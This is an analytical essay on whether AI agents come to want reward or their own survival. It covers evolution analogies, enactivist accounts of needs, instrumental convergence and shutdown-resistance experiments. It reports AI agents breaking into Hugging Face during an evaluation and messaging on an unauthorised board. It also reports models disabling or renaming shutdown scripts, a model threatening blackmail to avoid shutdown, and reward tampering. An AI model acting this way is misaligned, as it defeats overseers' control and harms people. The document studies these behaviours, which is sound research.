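This objection and the warning it is often used against rely on the same human example. If the objection is right, wireheading is less likely, but an agent also may not want what its designer wrote into the reward.

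Some algorithms are proven to converge on the policy with the most reward, but these proofs don't settle whether a trained AI will want reward, because they typically require the agent to keep trying every action. A robot that did this in the real world would soon try driving off a cliff. However, an agent that plans by predicting its future reward does seek reward fairly directly. A language model is also a harder case than the robot because it has read about rewards, tests and graders before its reinforcement learning begins, so the reward may strengthen thoughts about the grader that it already has.

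In July 2026, AI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the attack seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. This is hard to explain if trained agents never think about how they are scored, although curiosity about a scorer isn't the same as wanting reward for its own sake.

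### Our ancestors didn't know what fitness was

Selection can't strengthen a motive that no animal has. Soares himself notes that apes couldn't reason about genetic fitness, so they couldn't eat or mate for its sake. A modern language model has concepts such as honesty and human welfare before anyone rewards it for acting on them. Training might therefore give the model the intended motives more easily than evolution could have given apes a desire for genetic fitness.

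This difference is real, but it can't explain the whole gap in humans. People have long understood what grandchildren are, and someone who devoted their life to having as many as possible would probably have more. Yet wanting grandchildren is at most one motive among many. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, however, Cannell (2023) sees something close to a conscious pursuit of fitness in the nobility's concern with bloodlines and in the command to "be fruitful and multiply".

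Having the right concept also doesn't guarantee that training will make it the model's goal. A model that has a concept of honesty also has a concept of what a grader will accept as honest. If the grader makes no mistakes during training, aiming for honesty and aiming for the grader's approval earn the same reward.

### Eight billion people

Cannell's main objection is that evolution did very well with humans. He estimates that humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species, measured by something like the number of copies of their genes. He thinks Soares criticises a detail of the design and ignores this result. If intelligence usually made a species lose interest in reproducing, we might also expect to find the ruins of civilisations built by other animals that had died out. Cannell acknowledges that we couldn't have found ourselves in a world where our own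 ancestors had died out this way.

Commenters replied that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whether or not the population grows. Such a gene can leave everyone with fewer offspring as it spreads, like defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Cannell answered that the exact measure of success doesn't matter, because humans aren't a failure by any reasonable measure.

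The human record contains no example of extinction caused by a gap between what people want and what evolution selected for. But population size doesn't show what people want, because drives that aren't aimed at having many descendants can still produce many while conditions are suitable.

The verdict also depends on what we take the original goal to be. Byrnes asks how Ev would feel if medicine replaced human DNA with a different molecule that couldn't get cancer. She might be delighted if she wanted people to have descendants, but she would have lost everything if she wanted copies of their DNA. The ancient humans she designed would have been the same in either case, so we can't tell from their behaviour which goal she had.

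### The advantage of having many drives

Evolution gave brains many separate adaptations rather than one master goal. According to a comment on Soares's essay, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rejected the idea of animals as fitness maximisers in the late 1980s. They described adaptations that respond to things associated with fitness, such as food, mates, territory and kin.

Evolution's record also gives some reason for hope. Genes can't observe or correct a brain from moment to moment, yet most animals eat, avoid predators and care for young that need it. Separate drives can work from immediate cues, and several drives may be harder to exploit than one. Cannell describes the human set of drives as defence in depth, and a designer might similarly give an AI several specialised motives and safeguards.

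Evolution found these arrangements through an enormous number of deaths, but it solves easy problems by trial and error too, so the deaths don't show that the problem is hard for an engineer. The more important difference between evolution and an engineer is how much failure each can tolerate. Cannell says the layers of defence fail in many individuals, perhaps most, and that this is irrelevant to the species. A developer who runs millions of copies of one model can't count on some copies to offset the failures of others, because they all share the model's flaws.

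### Are AI systems wild or domesticated?

AI systems could also be subject to natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that they already are, because developers compete with each other, and that selfish systems will tend to win. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry describes the reply he wrote with Simon Friederich, in which they compare present-day AI to domesticated animals because developers decide which systems will "reproduce" and choose ones that are cooperative, friendly and obedient.

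Boudry adds that developers have even selected for obsequiousness, which shows a weakness in the comparison. Suppose a developer tests many versions of a model in each round and bases the next round on the ones users like. If flattering versions have a 60% chance of being kept and the others a 50% chance, flattery will spread from 10% of versions to about half in 12 rounds, although nobody asked for it. Breeding for friendliness can favour whatever looks friendly to the breeder. Competition may also limit the developer's choices, for example if customers leave a company whose models are more cautious.

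*Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* points out that evolution is a physical process, so it isn't confined to algorithms that people run on purpose. It needs only replicators that spread at different rates. A commenter called random developer thinks that AI systems meet this condition only loosely. New models inherit what worked in earlier ones, but through a slow process of human design. The commenter suggests that this process could speed up if models get better at passing condensed information from one run to another, or if developers find a way for models to keep learning after release.

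The commenter sees the first of these in the attack on Hugging Face. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Natural selection would also require agents to copy messages with changes, and some versions to spread because of how they affected the agents that read them. Copying a model's weights exactly isn't enough either because, as in Hintze's populations, selection can't act on exact copies unless different models are competing.

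The two views predict different things:

| What to observe | Natural selection | Domestication |
|---|---|---|
| Why one version has more copies than another | The version spreads through its own behaviour, such as copying itself | Developers chose to train and release it |
| A trait that developers try to remove | It keeps returning if it helps versions spread | It becomes rarer in later versions |
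| A version that its developer withdraws | Copies or descendants keep spreading | It disappears unless people choose to keep it |

Models with openly published weights fall between the two columns. A developer can't recall them, but people still decide whether to run them.

Boudry accepts that domestication could break down. He thinks the most likely accidental route to a rogue AI is for systems to "go feral", escaping human control and replicating on their own, and he suggests banning AI that can replicate itself. He expects that such systems would resist being switched off after enough rounds of selection without a breeder. But when developers choose a model's successors, its lineage continues if people find it useful, which doesn't require the model to want to survive.

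### How large is the gap?

In his exchange with leogao, Sotala distinguishes two versions of the argument from evolution. In the weak version, the purpose for which a behaviour was created doesn't keep guiding it when circumstances change, so an AI trained to pursue a goal in one context may not pursue it in another. Sotala accepts this. In the strong version, human history is good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart so far from the goal that it becomes practically unrecognisable. He rejects this because most people still want much of what their ancestors wanted.

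An AI's behavior can change greatly even if its motives stay the same. In an example from leogao, an AI wants all along to make tiny metal squiggles, and it pleases people only because they can turn it off. Once nobody can, it behaves very differently. A catastrophe could happen this way, but we can't learn from the human record how often training would produce such a system. Humans are a single case, and evolution, which produced their drives, differs from training in the ways Pope describes.

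We can't tell the direction of the gap from human history either. People had largely the same drives when the population grew to eight billion and when birth rates fell below replacement level in most countries. Someone who knew those drives in detail 10,000 years ago would have had trouble predicting either change.

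## Is a programmed survival goal a need of the agent's own?

Yoshida's simulated forager dies when its program ends the run. If someone deleted the lines of code that do this, the forager would keep moving around its grid as well as before, even after its battery figure dropped to zero, because the computer it runs on draws power from the wall. A rabbit that stops eating, by contrast, loses fat, then muscle, and eventually the organs it would need to digest a meal.

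Some philosophers and biologists argue that a number in a program can't be a need if nothing that makes up the agent depends on it. They would conclude that the forager does not need charge, however well it looks after its battery.

### Systems that make themselves

The philosopher Hans Jonas made an early version of this objection against cybernetics in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A machine with feedback, such as a thermostat, exists whether or not it is running, while an organism has to keep exchanging matter with its surroundings to exist. Jonas thought this gives an organism a concern with its own existence. The purpose a thermostat serves belongs to the people who want a warm house.

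In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave a more exact account of what organisms do. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if its processes continually make the parts that carry them out, along with a boundary around those parts. In a cell, enzymes help make the membrane's molecules, and the membrane holds the enzymes together. A robot factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes robots rather than factories. Its robots aren't autopoietic either, because they don't make their own parts.

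Heylighen (2026), in *Why LLMs are Not Sentient*, derives values from this kind of self-maintenance. An organism dies if it stops regenerating itself, so whatever helps it regenerate is good for it and whatever threatens that process is bad. He considers this the biological origin of feelings, and says today's AI systems have none because they aren't autopoietic.

Maturana and Varela did not originally draw this conclusion. Like Ashby, they described organisms as machines without purposes. Varela later changed his mind, and in a 2002 paper he and Andreas Weber used Jonas's ideas to argue that autopoiesis gives organisms purposes of their own. Many enactivists, who explain the mind through the activity of living bodies, have followed them. *Living systems* compares the two positions and argues that the dynamics between an organism and its environment don't justify the enactivists' talk of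 purposes.

A candle flame helps to keep itself going, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it. We can work out from this what has to happen for the flame to last, but not that lasting is good for the flame. An enactivist who holds that lasting is good for a cell has to explain what the cell has that the flame lacks.

A cell's needs are its own partly because the cell makes its own parts and boundary. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, argues that this isn't enough. A starving cell still produces itself until it dies, so by the original definition it is as autopoietic, or self-producing, as a well-fed one, and nothing in the definition makes starvation worse for it than plenty. He therefore adds adaptivity, an organism's capacity to regulate itself with respect to the limits within which it can live. A bacterium that swims towards sugar as its supplies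 run down has this capacity, but a flame doesn't, because it does nothing different as its wick runs out.

Ashby's homeostat responded to a limit, but Ashby chose that limit, and crossing it didn't endanger the magnets. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, similarly argue that giving a robot's program a body doesn't make its goals its own if a designer still sets what counts as good or bad from outside. They require an agent to bring about its own identity through its activity, as a cell does, and to be adaptive. None of the agents that learn from drive reduction meets the first condition, and a better reward function wouldn't enable them to meet it.

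### A rabbit and a shutdown script

This old argument has recently come up again over AI models. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told a chatbot to pursue a goal no matter what, then let it read that the company was about to shut it down. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton concluded, "They want to survive like we do." According to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell also thinks such models have a strong self-preservation instinct, which they acquire by imitating people, who want to stay alive.

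The psychologist and neuroscientist Peter J. Marshall disagreed in a 2026 article for The Conversation, which the Romanian news site Digi24 reported. He described tests in which models worked through simple maths problems and were warned that attempting the next one would shut down their computing environment. In some runs, the models moved or renamed the shutdown script, changed its permissions or replaced it with something harmless, then carried on with the problems.

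Marshall compares the model blocking the shutdown script with a rabbit running from a fox. Even when nothing is chasing it, the rabbit is digesting, repairing tissue and fighting infection. Every few days it rebuilds the lining of its gut from food that the lining absorbs. For the rabbit, staying alive consists of keeping these processes going. A model's activity doesn't make or replace the processors it runs on, which people maintain. Blocking the script kept the model on so that it could finish its task, but Marshall says this isn't the same as staying alive.

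Marshall also says that being off isn't the same as being dead, because death is irreversible. This part of the contrast is weaker. Clinics freeze human embryos for years and then thaw them, so a living thing can also stop and start again. If a company destroyed every copy of a model's weights, that would be as irreversible as a death. A model's reliance on equipment built by others can't be the difference either, since a patient on a ventilator also relies on such equipment. Marshall's case rests on the rebuilding that the patient's cells still do and a model never does.

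This doesn't contradict Russell's account of where the behaviour comes from, because a model could learn self-protection from human writing without having a body to rebuild. Marshall would only deny that such a habit gives the model a stake in the outcome like the rabbit's.

### What has to exist before evolution can start

Marshall rejects evolution as an explanation of what survival means to an individual, because selection isn't an instruction to any particular rabbit to stay alive. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, reach a similar conclusion working within the theory of learning agents. They start from a complaint by David Abel and colleagues that reinforcement learning has detailed descriptions of environments but no agreed definition of an agent.

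Hamidi and Deacon think evolution can explain a great deal, because a single requirement, surviving long enough to reproduce, has led to flight, vision and hearing without a separate score for any of them. They also suggest that patterns of activity within one brain might compete and replicate, which could give an animal new reward functions during its lifetime. They acknowledge that these mechanisms are hypothetical.

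Selection can begin only once something already maintains and copies itself, so evolution can't explain how such things arise. Experimenters usually skip this step. Hintze's language models, for example, could reproduce because their environment supplied the computation.

Biologists who study the origin of life face the same problem without an experimenter to help. The more popular theories start with a molecule, such as RNA, that serves as a template for its own copies. Hamidi and Deacon object that a sequence carries information only if some system can read it, just as a robot's program does nothing without a computer. They favour theories in which metabolism came first, as a self-sustaining set of chemical reactions that existed before genes. Supporters of RNA can partly answer the objection, because some RNA molecules also speed up reactions and could have been both the sequence and the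 system that read it.

Deacon described a hypothetical system of this kind in *Incomplete Nature* (2011). Two kinds of molecule speed up each other's formation, and a by-product of their reactions assembles into a shell that traps them. The reactions stop when the materials inside run out. If the shell breaks, the molecules meet fresh material, the reactions start again and another shell forms. The system repairs itself although it contains no instructions. It also spends much of its time inactive, so it doesn't quite fit Jonas's description of something that must keep going.

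Hamidi and Deacon's other addition is thermodynamics. Left alone, differences in temperature and concentration even out until a system reaches equilibrium, which for an organism is death. An organism needs a constant supply of energy and material to prevent this. Unlike a rabbit, a robot can go for years without using any energy and still be a robot.

They conclude that a theory of agency has to start from a system that spends energy to maintain itself. They consider this necessary but not sufficient to explain agency in humans. Their argument that it is necessary applies insofar as an agent's rewards originate in evolution or homeostasis. An engineer can write a reward for delivering parcels that has neither origin. The argument therefore explains why animals' drives go back to metabolism, but it doesn't establish that every agent must have a metabolism.

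### Hunger in an octopus

The functionalist reply is that a signal which governs behaviour as hunger does is a drive, whatever the agent is made of. Functionalism is the view that what makes something a mental state is its causal role. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry, although the physical states behind their hunger may be quite different, so hunger can't be one particular state of a mammal's brain.

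Suppose a robot has a signal that grows as its battery drains. The signal interrupts other tasks, makes the robot accept longer trips to a charger and fades after charging. A functionalist would say that the signal explains the robot's behaviour the way hunger explains a rabbit's. On this view, it doesn't matter that an engineer installed the signal, because the rabbit didn't choose its hunger either.

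The reply is convincing about drives, but the objection was about needs. A sick rabbit that has lost its appetite still needs food. Yoshida's forager has the drive without the need, because it has been trained to regulate a battery that it doesn't depend on to keep working. Putnam's octopus doesn't support the reply on this point, since it has a body to feed just as the mammal does.

A functionalist could extend the account and say that an agent needs whatever it can't work without. A real robot would then need charge, but a car would need petrol in the same sense, and Jonas would say that the need belongs to the driver. The two sides disagree about whether having a need takes more than being unable to work without something, and no observation of the robot's trips to the charger could settle that.

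### Machines that can come to harm

Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the era of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio ask whose goals these are, and propose building machines that have self-preservation as an overarching goal of their own.

Engineers usually protect a robot by making it tough. Man and Damasio suggest using soft materials that can be damaged, with sensors throughout the body, so that the machine can detect its own condition and act to keep it within limits. In Damasio's theory, feelings are the mental expression of the body's condition, and Man and Damasio hope that a machine built this way would have something equivalent to feelings. Man, Damasio and Neven later tried part of the idea in software, with the digit classifier that put its own learning rate at risk.

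The 2019 paper is a proposal, so it provides no evidence that such a machine would feel anything. Vulnerability alone can't be enough, because a balloon is vulnerable. Unlike a balloon, the machine would also respond to damage, which would make it more like an animal. It would still fail Maturana and Varela's test as long as people made all its parts, though a skin that grew back after a tear would bring it somewhat closer to passing.

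### A robot that slows down

Suppose a robot's processor slows as its battery drains, and runs at half speed when the battery has 50 of its 100 points of charge left. The robot uses one point per minute. Planning a route to the charger takes two minutes at full speed, and the drive takes ten.

If the processor always ran at full speed, the robot could wait until it had 12 points left. The slower processor changes this, because the robot loses more charge while it plans, which slows the planning further. If it starts to plan at charge $E_0$ and finishes at $E_1$, then

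$$\int_{E_1}^{E_0}\frac{E}{100}\,dE=\frac{E_0^2-E_1^2}{200}=2.$$

It must have at least 10 points left for the drive, so $E_0$ has to be at least $\sqrt{500}$, or about 22.4. If it starts with 21 points, it finishes planning with 6.4 left and stops before it reaches the charger. If it starts with fewer than 20, the battery goes flat before the plan is ready.

This robot at least partly meets Man and Damasio's requirement, because a low battery impairs its ability to do anything about the problem. If it learns to leave in time, it also does something like what Di Paolo requires, which is to act on a trend before the trend reaches the limit. But the robot doesn't make its battery or its processor, and someone could switch it off and store it. Jonas, Maturana and Varela, and Froese and Ziemke would all have grounds to say that it has no need of its own.

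In low-power mode, many phones slow their processors to make the battery last longer. They regulate their charge and work worse when it is low, but few people would say that a phone has a stake in being recharged. This is a reason to doubt that slowing down at low charge is enough to give an agent a need of its own.

Suppose a second robot has a processor that always runs at full speed, but an engineer has added pauses to its program that lengthen as the battery falls. If the processor uses the same power during a pause, both robots have to start planning at 22.4 points, and both get stranded if they wait until 21. A functionalist should therefore say that they have the same drive. However, the engineer could stop the second robot from slowing down by deleting the pauses, whereas she would have to change the first robot's hardware. This difference counts for anyone who thinks it matters whether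 the dependence on battery charge is part of the body, although neither robot makes its own parts.

The physical facts still matter for prediction. Suppose the battery gauge sticks at full. A robot with an ordinary processor gets no warning. The robot that slows down could notice that a two-minute plan now takes nearly eight minutes, as it does when planning starts at 30 points, and infer that the gauge is wrong. But the robot with the added pauses could do the same if the pauses depended on the battery's real voltage. An engineer can predict this by knowing what the voltage affects and what the robot can detect, without deciding whether the robot has a need.

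### Interests and behaviour

The dispute matters for what we owe to a machine. In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Ciaunica (2026) imagines that limited resources force us to unplug either an AI that perfectly mimics human emotion and begs to stay on, or a premature infant who can't plead. She argues that we should unplug the AI, which she considers at best a functional mimic.

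Her answer depends on both the enactive objection and her view that conscious experience is fundamental and autopoietic life is its necessary physical sign. Someone who rejects that view could agree that the AI has no bodily needs and still wonder whether it suffers. Needs in the enactive sense may also matter little morally. Bacteria make their own parts and regulate themselves, yet people kill them whenever they wash their hands. A functionalist who accepts that the robot has a drive still hasn't shown that going without charge feels bad to it.

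Whether a model has needs of its own doesn't settle how it will behave. Hinton and Russell infer what models want from how they behave in tests. Heylighen reasons in the other direction, arguing that the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what people intend, is much less severe than many assume because present-day AI doesn't maintain itself. That doesn't follow, since a model with nothing at stake can still disable a shutdown script. Marshall also denies that models have a will to survive, but says that their resistance can still be dangerous.

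The instructions researchers gave the models are more useful for predicting whether they will resist shutdown. In one experiment Marshall describes, resistance disappeared when researchers told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. In a much larger experiment, some resistance remained even with that instruction, and he calls the reason an open question.

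## How does wanting to survive differ from surviving for the sake of another goal?

An agent with no stake in its own existence may still have a reason to avoid shutdown. The parcel robot, for example, recharges only so that it can make its deliveries. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so capable agents with very different goals should tend to protect themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because agents with different goals converge on some of the same means.

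Hinton thinks AI models want to survive because, as he told Quanta Magazine, an agent that can set its own subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered that people don't work this way, since someone fetching a cup of coffee doesn't first gather resources and make sure that nobody can stop them. But a person fetching coffee has many other goals, the coffee isn't worth much, and hardly anyone wants to prevent the errand. Her example shows that having a goal isn't enough to produce strong self-protection, but it doesn't show under what conditions a goal would produce it.

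### Why most goals might favour staying on

Alexander Turner and colleagues stated the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They showed that in many environments, the best policy for most reward functions keeps the agent's options open.

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a hall with three rooms and stay in one of them. Each of these four final states has a reward drawn at random from the same range. If the robot is patient enough that the walk doesn't matter, it picks the state with the highest reward. Being off has the highest reward in a quarter of cases, so the robot stays on under three quarters of these reward functions. With 99 rooms, that share rises to 99%.

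None of these reward functions has a term for survival. Being off is one state among many, and the robot would choose it if that state had the highest reward. The result depends on treating all the reward functions as equally likely, whereas training makes some more likely than others.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) examines Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's attempt to extend the result to trained agents. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that gives the best behaviour in the situations it met in training. Then, for every reward function that favours shutdown in a new situation, there is an equally likely one, with two of the rewards swapped, that favours staying on. The more alternatives there are to being off, the more of these swapped functions there are.

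Thorstad objects that trained agents generalise. If they didn't, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be no more likely to leave an unattended albino snake alone than to steal it, because it had never seen one. He also points out that an agent may have several goals. If it cares about what people want, staying switched on may help with one goal and harm another, so the argument needs an account of how much each goal matters to the agent.

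### What shutdown costs each agent

Suppose a delivery robot's only goal is to make one delivery, worth 10 points. It loses at most 10 points if it is shut down before the delivery, and none if it is shut down afterward. A survival robot gets one point for each step it is alive, discounts future points by a factor of 0.99 per step and has a 0.1% risk of death per step. By the formula for the value of staying alive, it loses about 91 expected points whenever it is shut down.

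The difference is harder to see when a robot's work never ends. The table adds a courier robot whose goal is to make a delivery on every step, with each delivery worth one point and the same discount factor and risk.

| When someone switches the robot off | Delivery robot's loss | Courier robot's loss | Survival robot's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a delivery | Up to 10 | 91 | 91 |
| After a delivery | 0 | 91 | 91 |
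| When a replacement would do the work equally well | 0 | 0 | 91 |

The courier robot doesn't value survival for its own sake, but without a replacement it has as much reason to resist as the survival robot. The last row assumes that the courier robot cares whether parcels arrive. If it instead cares about collecting the reward for delivering them, a replacement doesn't help it.

These losses also determine how much an agent would give up to stay on. To cut the chance of shutdown from 100% to 50%, the delivery robot would give up as many as 5 points and the survival robot as many as 45.5. The survival robot is also more cautious about dangerous work. Suppose a job earns 10 points but has a 20% chance of destroying the robot before it finishes. The delivery robot expects 8 points and accepts. The survival robot would also expect 8 points from the job, but it refuses because it would expect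 to lose about 18 from the risk to its life.

Di Paolo told Quanta something similar. A robot that intrinsically cared about existing might ask to put off a task that would make it overheat, and if someone wanted to send it to Mars, it might tell them to go themselves. The magazine's essay concludes that Hinton's argument fails because self-preservation has to be an agent's core goal. That conclusion is too strong, because an instrumental reason to keep running can still lead an agent to resist shutdown, even though it isn't the kind of care Di Paolo describes.

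Thorstad argues that a request to stop can remove an agent's instrumental reason to stay on. Suppose the delivery robot also counts damage to the building as a loss of 100 points, and a request to stop leads it to estimate a 20% chance of such damage. Continuing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 points, so it prefers to stop. If the same damage counted against the survival robot, continuing would still be worth about 71 points. Thorstad's argument therefore works best for agents that care about what people are trying to prevent and care little about staying on for its own sake.

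### A reward maximiser that controls its own reward

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied an idealised learning agent, modelled on AIXI, that can alter its own inputs. They also made the agent's program part of its environment, so that outside events could change or destroy it. They found that, under reasonable circumstances, a reward-maximising agent of this kind behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive.

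Suppose a robot can get at most one point per step and earns an average of 0.05 points per step by delivering parcels. At the survival robot's discount factor and risk of death, a life of deliveries is worth about 4.5 points. If the robot can set its own reward to one on every step, the same life is worth about 91 points. Deliveries then add nothing, and its choices affect its total only by changing how long the rewards continue. The robot now gets one point for each step it stays alive, without anyone having designed that reward.

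This agent stays alive to collect reward, so its survival is still instrumental, but no behavioural test would distinguish it from the survival robot. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites a related result by Michael Cohen and colleagues that a reward maximiser's best strategy, if feasible, is to tamper with its reward while preserving itself.

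The argument holds only for an agent that seeks future reward, can tamper with that reward and receives none after death. The reward must also keep coming, because an agent that permanently silences a drive such as hunger gets its relief once and then has no further reason to stay alive.

### Shutdown tests on language models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the larger of the shutdown experiments that Marshall described. According to Thorstad, they tested thirteen models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over any other, it still resisted in 2% of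 runs.

In this test, a model has to stay on to finish its maths problems, so we would expect it to resist shutdown whether it wants to survive or to finish its task.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports an attempt to separate the two. The researchers ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs per condition, and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model was only trying to save its work.

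| What the researchers told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| The next request for a problem will shut you down | 7% |
| The same, with an earlier instruction to comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after we wipe you | 100% |
| Shut down after you finish the task | 100% |

The last condition is the most informative because it removes the delivery robot's reason to resist but not the survival robot's. Gemini complied every time, as did o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, in 500 runs each. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, so these results count against a strong wish to survive in this setting, but they can't rule out a weak one that instructions outweigh. The model's written reasoning also sometimes showed it suspecting a puzzle or a trick, so it may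 not have believed the threat.

Google DeepMind also tried Palisade's wording and found that it removed less of the resistance than DeepMind's own. The two experiments therefore had different results partly because their instructions were worded differently.

In the discussion below the report, a commenter argued that the models may still recognise that staying on would help them, but give explicit instructions more weight. A respondent distinguished a narrow version of instrumental convergence, in which a model resists because shutdown would stop its current task, from a general tendency to preserve itself that training might produce, and thought the narrow version was enough to explain the results. The commenter saw no real difference, since a model that thinks harder will find that staying on helps with more tasks. They disagreed about how far instrumental reasoning extends, but neither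 argument requires the model to value survival for its own sake.

Palisade also found that models resisted shutdown more when it told them they would never run again, TRT World reported. An agent that valued its existence might well respond this way, but so might one that aimed only to finish its task, since it couldn't do so later if it never ran again. The phrase also makes the scene more dramatic, so role-play could explain the result too.

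Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, which describes how the company tested the model, reports a different kind of test. According to Thorstad, Claude learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. The emails supplied both a threat and a way to counter it, much as a thriller would, so the test doesn't distinguish a wish to survive from continuing the story. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't seen this behaviour in practice. It adds that none of the three research groups whose tests it reviews claims that today's models have a stake in their own existence.

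### Models in worlds where they can starve

In shutdown tests, surviving usually helps the agent complete its task. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a test in which survival and the task conflict. Language models were put in a grid world where agents use energy, collect food and die when their energy runs out. Their instructions described these rules but didn't tell them to survive.

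In this test, the researchers told an agent to fetch treasure from the north. Without poison in the way, seven of the eight models always complied. When the only route crossed poison, three of those seven complied in a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. The eighth model, GPT-4o-mini, complied in half of trials without poison and a third with it.

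Masumori and Ikegami take the refusals as evidence of a survival instinct. But the instructions warned the agent that it would "die soon" after stepping on poison, and a dead agent can't collect treasure. The three models that always went ahead advanced about 6.7 squares on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe route, which suggests that the poison often stopped them before they reached the treasure. A model that cared only about the treasure could therefore have refused because it expected to fail. A better test would give the agent time to collect the treasure before it died.

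Another test put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials and two Gemini models did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of trials. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17% but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 50%.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less because it no longer took the threat as real. But a model playing a character would also change its behaviour when the story changed from a struggle for life to a game. The percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a gap that large would occur about 8% of the time if the added sentence made no difference.

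They trace these behaviours to human writing, which is full of reasoning about staying alive. This plausibly explains where the behaviours come from, but not whether the model has survival as a goal. A model could learn from human text to value its existence, or it could learn only to write what a person in danger would do. In the second case, its behaviour should depend heavily on how researchers describe the scene.

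Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied the danger more systematically. The simulation placed sixteen agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a nine-by-nine grid and changed how much food each needed per turn. Agents traded with each other most often when they needed a moderate amount of food.

| Food needed per turn | Trades | Attacks | Length of run in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
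| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 20 |

The number of attacks fell as food became scarcer, mainly because agents died sooner. Attacks also made up a smaller share of all actions, about 9% when food was scarcest compared with about 12% or 13% when it was most plentiful. If the agents fought to stay alive, we might expect scarcity to increase attacks. However, Pasichnyk ran most settings only once and with one model, and had no condition that could distinguish trying to survive from playing a part in a survival game.

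Other recent tests make role-play even more likely. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) uses a prompt that is labelled a scenario simulation, gives the model two choices, and requests both the thoughts it would show users and its "true inner thoughts". A model can satisfy this request by inventing a character who hides something. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (September 2026) describes a simulation by the company Emergence in which agents interacted for weeks or months and received live news. Longer runs may be more realistic, but they expose agents to so many influences that it is hard to tell which one led to a crime.

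### Changing the threat and leaving the rest alone

A researcher can learn more by changing one part of a scenario and measuring the effect. Suppose a model sorts a chief executive's messages and hides one that recommends discontinuing the model. It might be protecting itself, or it might have misjudged which messages matter. If it hides messages just as often when they don't threaten it, self-protection is a poor explanation.

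Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, used this method at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They independently varied twelve features of eleven scenarios, including whether the model faced replacement or restriction, and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models.

Järviniemi and colleagues also guarded against a common error. Researchers may adjust a threatening scenario until a model misbehaves, then remove the threat and find that it misbehaves less. The rate of misbehavior would probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the researchers stopped adjusting at a version where chance had helped raise it. Järviniemi's team therefore made their adjustments using random combinations of features and models.

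In UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the four features with the largest effects were giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. The threat to the model was not among them. A goal or a conflict multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by about 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%.

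This pattern fits models that act for goals in their instructions better than models concerned mainly with their own survival. It isn't decisive, because in some scenarios the unsanctioned action would do little to protect the model. UK AISI also cautions that a conflict might increase the behaviour just by drawing attention to the opportunity.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) varied the role a model played. They showed the model test scores for an old system and a slightly better new one, then asked it whether to upgrade, once as the old system and once as the new one. They counted self-preservation bias when the model favoured the old system in the first role and the new one in the second.

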